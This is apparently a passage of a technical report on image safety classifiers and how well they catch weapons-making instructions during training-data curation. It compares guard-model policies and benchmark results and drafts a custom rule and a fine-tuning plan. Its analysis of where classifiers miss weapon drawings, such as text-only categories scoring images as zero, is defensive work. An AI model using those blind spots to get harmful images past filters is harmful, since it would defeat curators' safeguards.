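When Helff and colleagues ran LlavaGuard on ImageNet with this policy, it put about 36,000 images in O6 and rated 11,000 of them unsafe, more than half of the 20,000 unsafe images it found. They attribute the size of the category to ImageNet's classes for assault rifles, rifles and tanks. But each ImageNet class has at most about 1,300 training images, so those three can supply only about 4,000. Many of the rest may show alcohol, since O6 also forbids promoting alcohol and ImageNet has classes for beer bottles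 and red wine. Helff and colleagues also give an example rationale in which a picture of a person holding a bottle of alcohol counts as a violation.

A curator therefore can't tell from an "unsafe, O6" label whether an image relates to weapons, let alone to making them. ImageNet consists of object photographs, so hardly any of the 11,000 images are likely to be instructions.

Llama Guard's category S2 also depends on legal status, because its example of a weapons crime is "producing unlicensed firearms". A drawing that shows how to make a firearm could help a licensed gunsmith or someone with no licence. A user in a chat may reveal whether they have a licence, but a model trained on the drawing will have users of both kinds, so the distinction is of little use to someone curating training data.

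### Which rules cover making a weapon

The dangerous-content rule in *ShieldGemma 2* forbids images that facilitate or encourage "activities that could cause real-world harm", and its first example is "building firearms and explosive devices". The rule has no condition about intent or legality. According to Google's model card, the prompt also instructs the model to follow the policy's specific language and not to interpret beyond it. This is the best wording among the default prompts for a drawing that shows how to build a firearm.

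The policy is less clear about other weapons. Its examples do not include chemical or biological weapons, so those fall under the general phrase about real-world harm. That phrase is broad enough to cover them, but a strict reader could also apply it to a chainsaw manual.

The image rule resembles an older one for text. Google's *Model Page* for the text-only ShieldGemma gives "accessing or building firearms and explosive devices" as an example of dangerous content in a user's prompt. The image version omits "accessing", so it probably doesn't cover a gun shop's advertisement.

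The published example of a training image for this rule shows an attack. To generate varied pictures, Google's software combined a topic, a setting, a region and an art style into a prompt for an image generator. The example prompt for dangerous content describes a pointillist painting of a man firing an assault rifle into a crowded market. Nobody could learn to make a weapon from this painting, and on a literal reading it may not even break the rule unless it encourages terrorism.

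If much of the training data resembles this example, ShieldGemma 2 has learned to associate "dangerous content" with armed people in threatening scenes, though one example isn't enough to establish that. Google generated about 10,000 images per rule and added 120,000 from the web, selected partly by using a text classifier that gave their captions more than a 10% chance of breaking one of the rules. Some of these web images may well be instructional, but *ShieldGemma 2* doesn't report how many. The model's high F1 on Google's own test could also mostly measure how well it recognises attacks.

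The ShieldGemma 2 team seems to have read the dangerous content rule narrowly when it relabelled UnsafeBench. It found so few violations in those images that it reported no F1 for that category. The appendix shows several pictures that UnsafeBench had classed as illegal activity but the team judged not to be dangerous content. This narrow reading is encouraging for a curator who wants to keep harmless depictions, but the evidence comes from the team's labels, not the model's.

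SingGuard's detailed taxonomy is more explicit. Its category B3, "Weapon manufacturing and illegal acquisition", lists the manufacture or modification of weapons first. The category also covers trafficking, criminal use of weapons, and acquiring dangerous chemicals and their precursors. B4 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, including spreading information about them.

But neither category appears in the default prompt. The policy that Ant Group ships with the model, reproduced in the *SingGuard* model card, has a single line for all of category B. It covers content involving "violent crime, weapons, other crimes, or public-safety threats" and does not mention manufacture. Read literally, it forbids any picture of a weapon. The model also gives the same label, "Real-World Crimes & Public Safety", whether the picture shows a weapon, a theft or a drug deal.

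SingGuard may still connect category B with manufacture because of how Ant Group trained it. For the training examples with written reasoning, a larger "teacher" model judged each item against the full rules, including sub-clauses and exceptions. Ant Group then paired many of those judgments with shorter versions of the policy so that SingGuard would learn the detailed rules behind a brief title.

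SingGuard's training data included pictures of weapons, which Ant Group treats as serious visual risks, and the model scored very well on ordinary photographs of weapons. Under the default policy, it probably flags both depictions of weapons and instructions for making them. *SingGuard* gives no separate results for B3 or B4, so we can't tell how well the model recognises weapons manufacture. A curator can replace the default policy with the wording of those two categories, but the model may not follow a replacement policy reliably.

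### How detailed is too detailed

An encyclopaedia's cutaway view of a musket and a production drawing with every dimension both show how a weapon fits together. A curator would normally want to keep the cutaway and remove the production drawing. A policy needs some threshold of detail to separate the two, and LlavaGuard's is the only policy here with an explicit threshold.

For substances, O6 allows general educational content about manufacture but not "detailed instructions that could facilitate their production". This clause would be close to what a curator needs if it covered weapons, but as written it does not apply to firearms.

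LlavaGuard's category O6 might unintentionally cover chemical weapons. It forbids content about making "illegal substances", and a nerve agent is an illegal substance in most countries, so a diagram of its production would break the rule as written. However, the category's title refers to substance abuse, and the images that Helff and colleagues labelled under it probably showed drugs, drink and tobacco. Relying on O6 to catch chemical weapons without testing it would be unwise.

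Category O5, on criminal planning, has a broader threshold. It allows content that helps people understand how crimes happen, unless it is detailed enough to provide a "roadmap for future crimes". Where making a particular weapon is a crime, a full set of assembly drawings for it would seem too detailed to be allowed.

The roadmap clause is weaker than it looks because it only limits what O5 allows. O5's list of forbidden content mentions people planning or committing crimes and content that encourages crime, but not instructions. LlavaGuard returns only one category per image, and its rationale is supposed to refer to that category's text. It seems most likely to put a drawing of a weapon in O6, where the wording favours passing it, so the roadmap clause may never be applied.

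ShieldGemma 2 and Llama Guard have no explicit threshold for detail, but the verbs in their rules partly serve as one. A cutaway drawing too coarse to build from does not "facilitate" building a firearm or "enable" the creation of one. How much detail is enough is a matter of judgment, and two careful annotators could easily disagree about a museum's technical drawing. Neither policy would resolve the disagreement. Under SingGuard's default line, the presence of a weapon is enough, regardless of detail.

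### Rules written for text

Llama Guard has the most specific wording on weapons of mass destruction, but Meta wrote it to judge a chatbot's responses. Chi and colleagues define S9 in Llama Guard 3 Vision as responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse the creation of indiscriminate weapons", and then list the five types in the table above. S2 likewise covers responses that enable non-violent crimes.

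Llama Guard 4 has a slightly different policy, whose categories describe content that "AI models should not create". Taken literally, that could not apply to an ordinary photograph from the web. The model would presumably apply the rule more loosely and classify content by whether it helps someone make a weapon. S9 now covers only content that enables the creation of such weapons and no longer mentions encouragement or endorsement, but this narrowing does not affect a curator looking for instructions.

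The form of the prompt could matter more. Meta lets users include either the full description of each category or only its title, and its complete example prompt uses only the titles. Neither "Indiscriminate Weapons" nor "Non-Violent Crimes" mentions making weapons, so anyone who copies that example relies on what the model learned in training about what those categories cover.

Llama Guard also splits weapons across several categories, which makes screening awkward. S9 covers explosive weapons only if they are high-yield, such as cluster munitions. Instructions for a small explosive device could fall under S2 as a weapons crime, or under S1 (violent crimes) if they serve an attack. A curator who counted only S9 flags would miss firearms, which S9 does not cover, and might miss small explosives too. Collecting flags from all three categories and sorting them afterwards is safer.

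Chi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.995 for S9, but this score comes from the test on text replies and is not a result for images. A reply that explains how to make a chemical weapon will usually name the weapon, so the text alone may be enough for a near-perfect score.

Chi and colleagues do not give the number of S9 items in the test, or results by category for users' messages. S2 had an F1 of 0.917, but the category combines firearms with fraud, hacking, drugs and other crimes, so the score for weapons alone is unknown. Neither score measures how well the model would find a weapon drawing in a training corpus.

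OpenAI explicitly limits two of its endpoint's categories to text. The "illicit" category covers "advice or instruction on how to commit illicit acts", and "illicit/violent" covers the same content when it also refers to violence or "procuring a weapon". If a developer sends an image with no text, the endpoint returns a score of 0 for both.

That zero is dangerous in a screening pipeline because it looks the same as a confident "safe" score. A script that keeps every image scoring below 0.1 on "illicit/violent" would keep the whole corpus. The endpoint's output lists which input types each score applies to, and a curator should check that list before using any score.

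Adding the caption would produce a real score for these categories, but the score would reflect only the caption's words. Seven of the endpoint's thirteen categories apply only to text, including all those for hate and harassment. This may partly explain its 45% recall in the Darmstadt comparison, where the test images covered hate as well as violence and nudity.

OpenAI has one category for instructions that accepts images, but it covers self-harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports accuracy for it only on text. The measure is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. When the model was released in September 2024, it scored 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.725 for "illicit/violent".

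### Four pictures under each policy

The next table applies the policies' wording to the four earlier pictures: a rifle in a museum case, soldiers firing in a war, a labelled assembly drawing of a weapon, and an ordinary workshop photograph showing one step in making a weapon. The entries are interpretations of the policy text, not test results. They assume that the classifier gets the image without a caption and that Llama Guard's rules apply to images.

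| Policy | Museum rifle | Soldiers firing | Assembly drawing | Workshop photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard, default | Pass | Probably flag, as violence | Probably pass under O6, but O5 could apply if making the weapon is a crime | Pass |
| Llama Guard, full descriptions | Pass | Pass | Flag for an unlicensed firearm or an indiscriminate weapon, otherwise unclear | Pass |
| ShieldGemma 2, dangerous content | Pass | Probably pass | Flag for a firearm or explosive device, probably flag for other weapons | Pass |
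| OpenAI moderation | Pass | Flag, as violence | Pass | Pass |
| SingGuard, default | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| SingGuard, B3 and B4 only | Pass | Probably pass | Flag | Pass |

The policies treat the soldiers differently because several have a separate rule on violence. LlavaGuard's category O2 forbids images of people engaging in violence but allows content that discusses historical events, so it could either forbid or allow a famous press photograph. OpenAI shows a frame from a war film that scored above 0.8 for violence. Its endpoint would therefore tend to flag the battlefield and pass the assembly drawing, the opposite of what a curator looking for weapons-making instructions needs. ShieldGemma 2 also has a rule against shocking or gratuitous violence, but a curator can leave it out because the model checks images against one rule at a time.

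SingGuard's default policy flags both the drawing and the museum rifle because each picture contains a weapon. If the drawing showed only one component that didn't look like a weapon, that part of the policy would no longer clearly apply. ShieldGemma 2's rule would still cover the component, because a picture of one part can facilitate building the whole weapon, but the model would have to recognise what the part was for.

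The workshop photograph passes under all the policies, mainly because the image alone doesn't reveal what the person is making. Both ShieldGemma 2's rule and SingGuard's B3 would cover a step in building a firearm if the classifier knew the person was making one.

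## Writing a new weapons-making rule into the prompt

No built-in policy fits, but a guard model's policy is plain text in the prompt, so developers can write a better one without retraining the model. However, published tests suggest that most guard models follow new policies poorly.

### What the rule has to settle

The rule should name the weapons it covers, because each built-in policy is vague about some weapons or leaves them out. It should also specify making, assembling and modifying weapons, because a rule that only mentions "weapons" may lead the classifier to flag photos of rifles in a museum.

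It is best to leave intent and legal status out of the rule, since a drawing shows neither, but they are easy to include by mistake. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested guard models under five policies that Google's Gemini wrote. The middle policy forbids instructions for making weapons or explosives, but only "with the intent to harm others". Its example of a violation is a step-by-step diagram, "especially when paired with violent ideological text". A diagram without such text fits that wording less well, though a model could learn just as much from it.

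Words like "detailed" and "facilitates" leave the threshold of detail to the classifier. It is better to list visible features, such as numbered steps, measurements, quantities, or labels showing how parts connect. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the test policies in *PolicyShiftGuard* in a similar way, writing each one as a combination of predefined visible facts, such as "contains a real modern weapon". Some facts trigger a block, and others, such as a news or laboratory setting, cancel the trigger under certain policies. With a rule like this, reviewers who disagree about an image can work out whether they disagree about what it shows or about what the policy should allow.

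The exceptions need the most care. "Educational content is allowed" would exempt almost every instruction manual, because instructions are educational. It's safer to describe the permitted material by what it shows, such as museum photographs, overview drawings, storage advice, or ordinary metalworking lessons. A weapons-making rule also needs a sentence like the one in one of Song and colleagues' strict nudity policies, which states that an artistic or educational context does not override the blocked conditions.

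Here is a short rule along these lines:

> **No weapons-making instructions.** The image must not contain content that helps a person make, assemble or modify a firearm, an explosive device, or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This rule forbids steps in order, and drawings or labelled photographs with enough measurements, quantities or connections between parts for a viewer to carry out a step. It allows weapons on display or in use, news and historical pictures, overview drawings too general to build from, advice on safe handling and storage, and ordinary workshop, engineering and chemistry teaching. Forbidden content remains forbidden in a historical, educational or safety setting. Ignore whether the activity is legal and what the author intended.

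Read literally, this rule passes the museum rifle and the soldiers and flags the labelled assembly drawing. It still passes the workshop photograph unless some text shows what the person is making. Whether an image is "too general to build from" remains a judgment call, so a curator will probably need to add descriptions of a few borderline cases after reviewing the first flagged images.

### Fitting the rule to each model's prompt

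The new rule should follow the prompt format used in the model's training. This is easy with ShieldGemma 2 because its prompt takes a single rule, and the sample rule copies the opening words of Google's own rules. *ShieldGemma 2* invites users to supply their own policies but cautions that the team did not fine-tune the model for any policies other than its original three.

LlavaGuard's policy has a "Should not" list and a "Can" list for each of its nine categories. Helff and colleagues suggest editing it by moving a line from one list to the other, declaring a whole category "non-violating", or adding and removing categories. For weapons-making, a user can either rewrite the weapons category, O6, or add a tenth category. If O6 is rewritten, the model might keep applying the version it learned in training. A tenth category avoids the old associations, but the model has never produced its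 label. The user also has to add the new name to both the policy and the template at the end of the prompt, because the template lists every category the model may return. Both versions are worth testing on the same labelled images.

LlavaGuard returns only one category per image, so it may label a violent picture that also contains instructions as violence. Switching off the other categories should prevent that, but Helff and colleagues switched off at most three at a time in training, so a prompt with eight switched off would be unlike those the model was trained on.

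Asking for a different output format is risky because the classifier may ignore the request. Piao and colleagues showed QwenGuard a street photograph, asked how many cars were approaching, and told it to reply with only the letter of the right option. It returned a safety verdict in JSON instead. On BLINK, a test of visual perception, QwenGuard-7B scored 12%, while Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model with no safety training, scored 55%. If a curator adds a field such as "level of detail" to QwenGuard's template, the model may therefore never fill it in. Asking LlavaGuard for a more careful rationale doesn't help either, because the model writes its rating first and the rationale can't change it.

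### Can LlavaGuard take a new category?

Helff and colleagues describe their LlavaGuard taxonomy as easy to extend. However, a comparison of guard models by Piao and colleagues lists LlavaGuard as allowing exemptions and edits within its nine categories, but "no new categories/entries". Neither group reports the effect of adding just one category to LlavaGuard's usual policy.

LlavaGuard's training data gives some reason to agree with Piao and colleagues. About 2,200 of the dataset's 5,466 samples have an altered policy, and every alteration removes a restriction. In some samples, the alteration changes the label from "unsafe" to "safe". In others, Helff and colleagues switched off up to three categories irrelevant to the image, so the label stayed the same. No sample pairs an image that the default policy permits with a new rule that forbids it, as would happen with a weapon drawing under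 a new weapons-making rule.

The altered samples may also teach a model to ignore the detailed wording of the rules. Helff and colleagues mark each exempt category with a statement that it is non-violating, and the matching rationales end with a standard explanation. A model could get these samples right just by finding the statement and checking the category's name. The original Llama Guard has a similar bias because Inan and colleagues altered its training policies by deleting the violated categories.

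To measure how well a model handles these exemptions, Helff and colleagues define a Policy Exception Rate (PER) and combine it with balanced accuracy into a Policy Exception Score (PES):

PER = exceptions answered correctly ÷ all exceptions

PES = (2 × PER × balanced accuracy) ÷ (PER + balanced accuracy)

The right answer to every exception is "safe", so a model that answers "safe" to everything has a PER of 100%. Its balanced accuracy is 50%, which gives it a PES of (2 × 100 × 50) ÷ 150, or 66.7. A model that answers "unsafe" to everything has the same balanced accuracy but a PES of zero.

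Llama Guard 3 Vision's published PES of 66.92 is almost exactly that, and it fits the model's balanced accuracy only if the PER is 100%. The same calculation gives the PER for other models in the comparison:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | PER, calculated | PES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model that always answers "safe" | 50.0% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 50.28% | 100% | 66.92 |
| ImageGuard | 70.98% | 17% | 27.00 |
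| GPT-4o | 72.92% | 82% | 77.29 |
| LlavaGuard 7B | 90.84% | 89% | 89.85 |

LlavaGuard's score of 89% on the exceptions is impressive because it also catches 91% of violating images, which it couldn't do by labeling everything safe. Changing the policy barely affects ImageGuard's results. When Helff and colleagues replaced their policies with ImageGuard's own, its recall fell from 83% to 80% and its balanced accuracy from 71% to 70%.

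None of this shows whether LlavaGuard will enforce an added rule. Testing that requires changing the policy in both directions.

### The same pictures under five policies

Piao and colleagues' benchmark, SafeEditBench, comes closer. They took unsafe images from LlavaGuard's test set and made a harmless version of each with an image editor, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. Human annotators then labelled the roughly 120 images under each of the five Gemini-written policies. The most permissive policy, L1, allows every image in the set. The strictest, L5, is the moral code of an imaginary theocracy. It forbids pictures of kissing, and the annotators labelled 59% of the images unsafe under it.

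The scores below are F1 in percent, except for L1, where Piao and colleagues used accuracy because there is nothing to catch.

| Model | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no safety training | 47.46 | 20.59 | 37.36 | 70.87 | 70.34 | 48.68 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 49.15 | 16.67 | 31.82 | 66.13 | 64.62 | 44.16 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 16.10 | 13.56 | 32.61 | 66.02 | 52.34 | 32.76 |
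| ShieldGemma 2 | 44.92 | 5.63 | 14.12 | 37.29 | 51.06 | 27.50 |
| Llama Guard | 100 | 0 | 0 | 42.37 | 0 | 22.73 |

The overall scores don't match the plain averages of the five columns, which are 49.3, 45.7, 36.1, 30.6 and 28.5, but the ranking is the same either way.

The model with no safety training scores highest here. QwenGuard-7B, from the same model family, trails it by 16 points, despite beating it by 27 on LlavaGuard's own benchmark (84.57 to 57.08). We would expect this if QwenGuard had learned the Darmstadt policy and kept applying it regardless of the prompt. LlavaGuard-7B's deficit of 4.5 points is less certain because it has a different base model. The L1 percentages also all correspond to whole numbers of images out of 118, so a handful of images could account for the gap.

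Even the better scores are weak. A classifier that flagged every image would have an F1 of about 74 under L5, higher than that of any model in the table. The best version of SafeGuard-VL, which Piao and colleagues trained to adapt to new policies, scored 49.43 overall, less than a point above the untrained model.

One of Piao and colleagues' examples uses a policy, L2, that permits museum and documentary pictures of guns. They gave the policy to QwenGuard with a photograph of an old revolver in what looks like a museum display. QwenGuard rated the picture unsafe because it might encourage the use of weapons, while their own model, SafeGuard-VL, passed it. They chose this example to show their model at its best, and SafeGuard-VL's rationale mentions harms, such as sabotage, that are not in the published text of L2. Still, QwenGuard's mistake is the one a curator should fear most, because the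 model flagged the gun even though the exception was in the prompt.

### Does the answer change when the rule changes?

A model can score fairly well on a benchmark like this by recognising unpleasant pictures and ignoring the policy. Song and colleagues designed PolicyShiftBench (July 2026) to expose models that do this. It pairs each of 265 images with seven or eight different policies on average, which makes 2,000 cases. All but three of the images are permitted under some policies and forbidden under others.

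Each set contains one rule from each of seven areas, including violence, regulated goods, privacy and text in images. To label the cases, Song and colleagues had three vision-language models record the visible facts in each picture, took the majority answer, and applied the policies to those facts by computer. People who judged the cases without seeing the labels reached the same answer 88% to 90% of the time.

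The main measure is the Policy Shift Score (PSS), which works in four steps:

1. Group the cases that have the same image and test the same risk area.
2. Within each group, list every pair of cases whose correct answers differ. These are the flip pairs.
3. Divide the number of flip pairs in which the model gets both answers right by the total number of flip pairs in the group.
4. Average the result over all groups that have at least one flip pair.

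If a photograph of a rifle appears three times, twice under rules that forbid it and once under a rule that permits it, there are two flip pairs. A model that passes the permitted case but flags only one of the forbidden ones gets one pair right, for a group score of 50%.

A classifier that always gives the same answer, whether "safe" or "unsafe", gets a PSS of zero. Tossing a coin for each case would give about 25, since both answers in a pair would be right a quarter of the time.

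Half of the cases are in the Adaptive split, which uses policies that PolicyShiftGuard was also trained on. The Shift split uses policies that Song and colleagues held out of training.

| Model | Average F1 | PSS, Adaptive | PSS, Shift | PSS, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| SafeGuard-VL (7B) | 51.0 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 36.1 | 4.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
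| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no safety training | 20.6 | 9.5 | 0.0 | 4.8 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 39.2 | 10.2 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B, no safety training | 49.4 | 32.1 | 22.6 | 27.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 45.4 | 55.9 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 73.8 | 70.4 | 72.1 |

The first five models do far worse than a coin toss, so they must be giving the same answer for most images regardless of the rule. SafeGuard-VL is the most extreme case, with a respectable F1 of 51 but a PSS of 4, even though its developers built it to follow changing policies. The comparison does not include LlavaGuard.

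The prompt may explain part of this. The benchmark's standard prompt combines seven rules and requires a "true" or "false" answer, whereas ShieldGemma 2 was trained to judge one rule at a time and answer "Yes" or "No". A curator who gave ShieldGemma 2 a single weapons-making rule in its usual format might get better results. This explanation is less convincing for QwenGuard, which was trained on long policies with many categories.

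Large general models do much better than the small guards, and newer ones may do better still. Letting a general model reason before it answers also helps. Reasoning raised the average PSS of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.6 to 29.8, but made the model much slower. A strong general model is therefore a better starting point than Llama Guard 4 or ShieldGemma 2 for a curator who wants to use a custom rule without training anything, at least for a small collection.

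PolicyShiftGuard-7B has the best score, but on its developers' own benchmark. It also scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench, compared with 48.7 for the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is more persuasive evidence because another group built that benchmark. In the Adaptive split, its accuracy was lowest, at 70%, in the category relevant here, which covers violence and weapons. On the same cases, GPT-5.4 scored 78%, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, a tiny general model that flagged almost nothing, scored 63%.

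### Rules supplied at run time

SingGuard's developers trained it to treat the policy as something that changes, including examples in which an added rule makes a previously safe item unsafe. Their benchmark has a section of 2,000 cases for testing this, in four groups of 500:

| Under the default policy | Under the supplied rules |
|---|---|
| Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Safe | Safe |
| Unsafe | Safe |
| Safe | Unsafe |

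Each case also includes rules that don't apply to the content, so a model can't succeed by treating every new rule as relevant. Half of the correct answers are "safe", so a model that always gives the same answer would score 50%.

*SingGuard* reports that average accuracy with rules supplied at run time was 0.6465 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model with no safety training, and 0.7415 for SingGuard in slow mode. SingGuard still got about one case in four wrong. Only the last group in the table resembles adding a weapons-making rule, and the average over all four groups doesn't show how well the model did on that one.

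The developers chose test cases in which the rules matter, whereas most pictures in a web crawl are nowhere near the boundary of any weapons rule. SingGuard's 26% error rate on this test is therefore a better guide to its performance on difficult images, such as cutaway drawings and annotated photographs, than to the share of a corpus it would mislabel.

### LlavaGuard under Google's rules

Google's test of ShieldGemma 2 also shows how LlavaGuard performs with a policy other than its own. Google ran LlavaGuard 7B twice on each of its three image sets, once with LlavaGuard's original policy and once with Google's rule and prompt. The table gives the recall that *ShieldGemma 2* reports, along with false positive rates calculated from its precision figures and the share of violating images.

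| Image set | Images that violate Google's rule | Original policy: recall | Original policy: false positive rate | Google's rule: recall | Google's rule: false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 39% | 93.1% | 66% | 98.9% | 31% |
| Dangerous content | 67% | 100% | 100% | 89.6% | 39% |
| Violence and gore | 32% | 100% | 81% | 100% | 71% |

The dangerous content set is the one closest to weapons-making. With its original policy, LlavaGuard's result there matches flagging every picture.

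This doesn't prove that LlavaGuard malfunctioned. If many of the harmless images show armed people in threatening scenes, like the market gunman in Google's training example, they may break LlavaGuard's rule on violence but not Google's rule on dangerous content.

With Google's rule in the prompt, LlavaGuard stopped flagging about 61% of the harmless images and missed about 10% of the violating ones. So the model responds to a rule from outside its taxonomy, which is evidence against the strictest reading of "no new categories". But the team replaced the whole prompt, going from nine categories to one rule and changing the output from JSON to "Yes" or "No", and any of those changes could have reduced the flags. The same change of prompt made little difference for violence.

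Even with this improvement, LlavaGuard scored only about the same as a general model. Its F1 on dangerous content under Google's rule was 85.8, compared with 84.2 for Gemma 3 without safety training and 91.0 for GPT-4o mini. The conflicting figures in Google's model card also reduce confidence in these numbers.

### How far the results carry over to weapons-making images

None of these benchmarks is known to test images that teach someone how to make a weapon. Two might contain some, but neither reports separate results for them.

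| Benchmark | What it contains | Weapons-making images? |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard's test set | Pictures from a database rated for morality, plus web searches, labelled mostly under the default policy | No known examples, and no category for them |
| SafeEditBench | Images from LlavaGuard's test set and their edited twins | Policy L3 forbids weapon-making diagrams, but there is no sign that any image shows one |
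| PolicyShiftBench | Pictures labelled by visible facts in seven risk areas | No relevant label |
| SingGuard's benchmark | Images and text covering more than 80 types of risk | Possibly, since its taxonomy includes weapons manufacture |
| Google's dangerous content set | About 500 generated images | Possibly, since the rule names building firearms |

PolicyShiftBench is the easiest to check because Song and colleagues publish every label and rule. Its weapon labels cover real modern weapons, everyday tools used as weapons, and toy or science-fiction weapons. All three apply to weapons visible in the picture. The label closest to covering assembly drawings is in the brand safety section and covers blueprints and technical line drawings of products. A policy for manufacturers blocks such images to stop designs from leaking.

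The bad results probably carry over to weapons-making instructions. Recognizing a rifle in a picture is much easier than judging whether a drawing has enough detail to build from. If a guard model can't change its answer about a rifle when the rule changes, it is unlikely to apply a subtle rule about instructions. On this evidence, relying on Llama Guard 4, ShieldGemma 2 or QwenGuard to enforce a new weapons-making rule written into the prompt would be unwise.

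The good results carry over less well to a weapons-making rule. PolicyShiftGuard-7B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview can often match visible objects to changing rules, but they have not been shown to recognise an unlabelled weapon component or tell a rough cutaway from a working drawing. The policies in PolicyShiftBench are also short, structured and in English, so a long policy with many exceptions could be harder to follow.

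One part of the sample rule, the permission to keep pictures of weapons on display, does resemble what PolicyShiftBench tests. In the benchmark, a school policy blocks all real modern weapons, while a policy for general social media allows them. A model with a high PSS is more likely to keep the picture of the museum rifle when the rule allows it.

A curator can test the rest without handling dangerous material by using a harmless stand-in, as O'Brien and colleagues did when they filtered text. With furniture as the stand-in, for example, the curator would collect catalogue photographs, assembly drawings and workshop pictures, and run the same images under two rules. The first rule forbids instructions for building furniture but allows photographs of finished furniture, and the second does the reverse. A classifier that applies the policy should flag the assembly drawings under the first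 rule and the catalogue photographs under the second, and the curator can score the changes in its verdicts with the PSS.

If a model fails this test, it doesn't follow the rule closely enough to be relied on for a weapons-making version. Passing shows that it can tell instructions from depictions when the object is familiar, but it may still fail to recognise the parts of a weapon.

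## Fine-tuning a guard model for weapons-making content

If no guard model follows a weapons-making rule well enough from the prompt alone, a developer can train one on examples. The work has five steps:

1. Write down the visible facts, or attributes, that decide whether an image breaks the rule.
2. Collect images in matched groups, so that the violating and harmless ones look alike.
3. Label the attributes and derive the verdicts from them.
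4. Fine-tune a model on images paired with several different rules.
5. Test it on images and rules that were not in the training data.

Fine-tuning a guard model takes little compute. Helff and colleagues trained each LlavaGuard model in under four hours on five A100s, a common type of data-centre processor. Song and colleagues trained PolicyShiftGuard on four A100s and recorded 1.7 hours for the first stage and 41 minutes for the second stage of the 7B version. Preparing the images takes most of the effort and carries nearly all of the risk.

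### How much data other guard models used

Published recipes differ in size by a factor of more than a hundred.

| Model | Training data | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 4,571 samples | People chose the rating and category, and a model wrote the rationale |
| PolicyShiftGuard | 6,816 samples from 2,945 images | Three models described the images, and fixed rules produced the verdicts |
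| SafeGuard-VL | About 100,000 captioned images, then LlavaGuard's training set | Two models wrote the captions |
| ShieldGemma 2 | About 10,000 generated images for each of three rules, plus 120,000 web images | Gemini, Google's general model |
| SingGuard | About 600,000 samples with images, plus 2.5 million text samples | Several open models that had to agree |

Much of the difference comes from how many kinds of harm each model covers. LlavaGuard had about 500 samples for each of its nine categories, which was enough to raise balanced accuracy on the Darmstadt test from 61% to 91%. PolicyShiftGuard had about 1,000 samples per category, many of which reuse the same image with a different policy. SingGuard's 600,000 samples cover more than 80 types of risk, an average of fewer than 7,500 per type. ShieldGemma 2 had the most, with about 50,000 images per rule.

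Training on more examples of a category doesn't guarantee better accuracy in it. Violence and weapons was the largest category in both stages of PolicyShiftGuard's training, with over a quarter of the samples, but the 7B model was least accurate in that category under familiar policies.

One or two thousand carefully matched images seem a reasonable start for a single weapons-making rule. This is a guess based on the smaller fine-tuning recipes, which were used to train models to recognise visible things such as nudity or a rifle. Judging whether a drawing has enough detail to build from is harder and may take more images. Either way, the set should contain many more harmless images than violating ones, because a web crawl contains so many kinds of harmless image and they are easy to get.

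### Describe the image first, then apply the rule

An annotator deciding whether a picture is "unsafe" has to judge both what the picture shows and what the policy forbids. Song and colleagues separated these judgments when they labelled PolicyShiftGuard's training images, using the same method as for their benchmark. Three models answered yes-or-no questions about each image, and a short program then applied each policy to the majority answers.

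For example, one policy blocks real graphic violence unless the image is a news or historical record or shows a combat sport. If the policy changes, the developer reruns the program and nobody has to look at the images again.

The three models all agreed on 97.5% of 475,569 answers. This rate is less impressive than it sounds because each image had 53 questions, many about things that were obviously absent. The models still disagreed on an average of about 1.3 questions per image. People later checked a sample of the finished labels and judged 95% of them reasonable.

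A weapons-making rule could use the following attributes.

| Attribute | Who can answer |
|---|---|
| The image shows or names a weapon or weapon part | A model in most cases, a specialist for unlabelled parts |
| It shows steps in order | A model |
| It gives measurements or quantities | A model |
| It shows how parts connect | A model |
| A viewer could carry out a step from it | A specialist |
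| It gives only handling, storage or safety advice | A trained annotator |
| It has a museum, news or teaching setting | A model |

The program would flag an image if it shows or names a weapon; contains steps, measurements or connections; and has enough detail for a viewer to carry out a step. It would pass an image that gives only safety advice. The weapons-making rule does not depend on the setting, but the setting is worth recording because other rules used in training can depend on it.

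This gives the four earlier pictures the same verdicts as the written rule does, as long as the specialist finds the assembly drawing detailed enough.

The workshop photograph, which passes, is easy to mislabel during data collection. If it came from a page of weapons-making instructions, the collector knows what it is for and will want to label it as a violation. A model trained on such labels with only the images would learn to flag ordinary pictures of hands and tools. The collector should either label the photograph by what it shows or include the caption in the training example, in the same form that the classifier will get it during screening.

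Song and colleagues count an undecided attribute as absent. This didn't affect their data because every vote produced a majority. In a weapons-making set, an undecided answer is more likely to mean that nobody recognised a part, so a specialist should review it.

### Collecting matched images

Public collections such as Open Images can supply many of the depictions, and Song and colleagues have published their training examples and rules. Both label visible weapons, not instructions for making them. Among the models covered here, SingGuard comes closest to a ready-made classifier when the prompt includes the wording of its weapons-manufacture category. A developer should measure how well that works before training a model.

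A training set needs all four of the combinations below.

| | Explains how to make it | Doesn't explain how to make it |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon | A labelled assembly drawing | A museum photograph, or an overview drawing of the same weapon |
| Harmless object | Furniture instructions, a metalworking lesson | A catalogue photograph |

If the set had only weapon drawings and catalogue photographs, a model could get every label right by flagging all weapons or all diagrams. The overview drawing and the furniture instructions prevent both shortcuts. The best pairs are closely matched, such as two drawings of the same object in the same style, only one of which has enough detail to follow.

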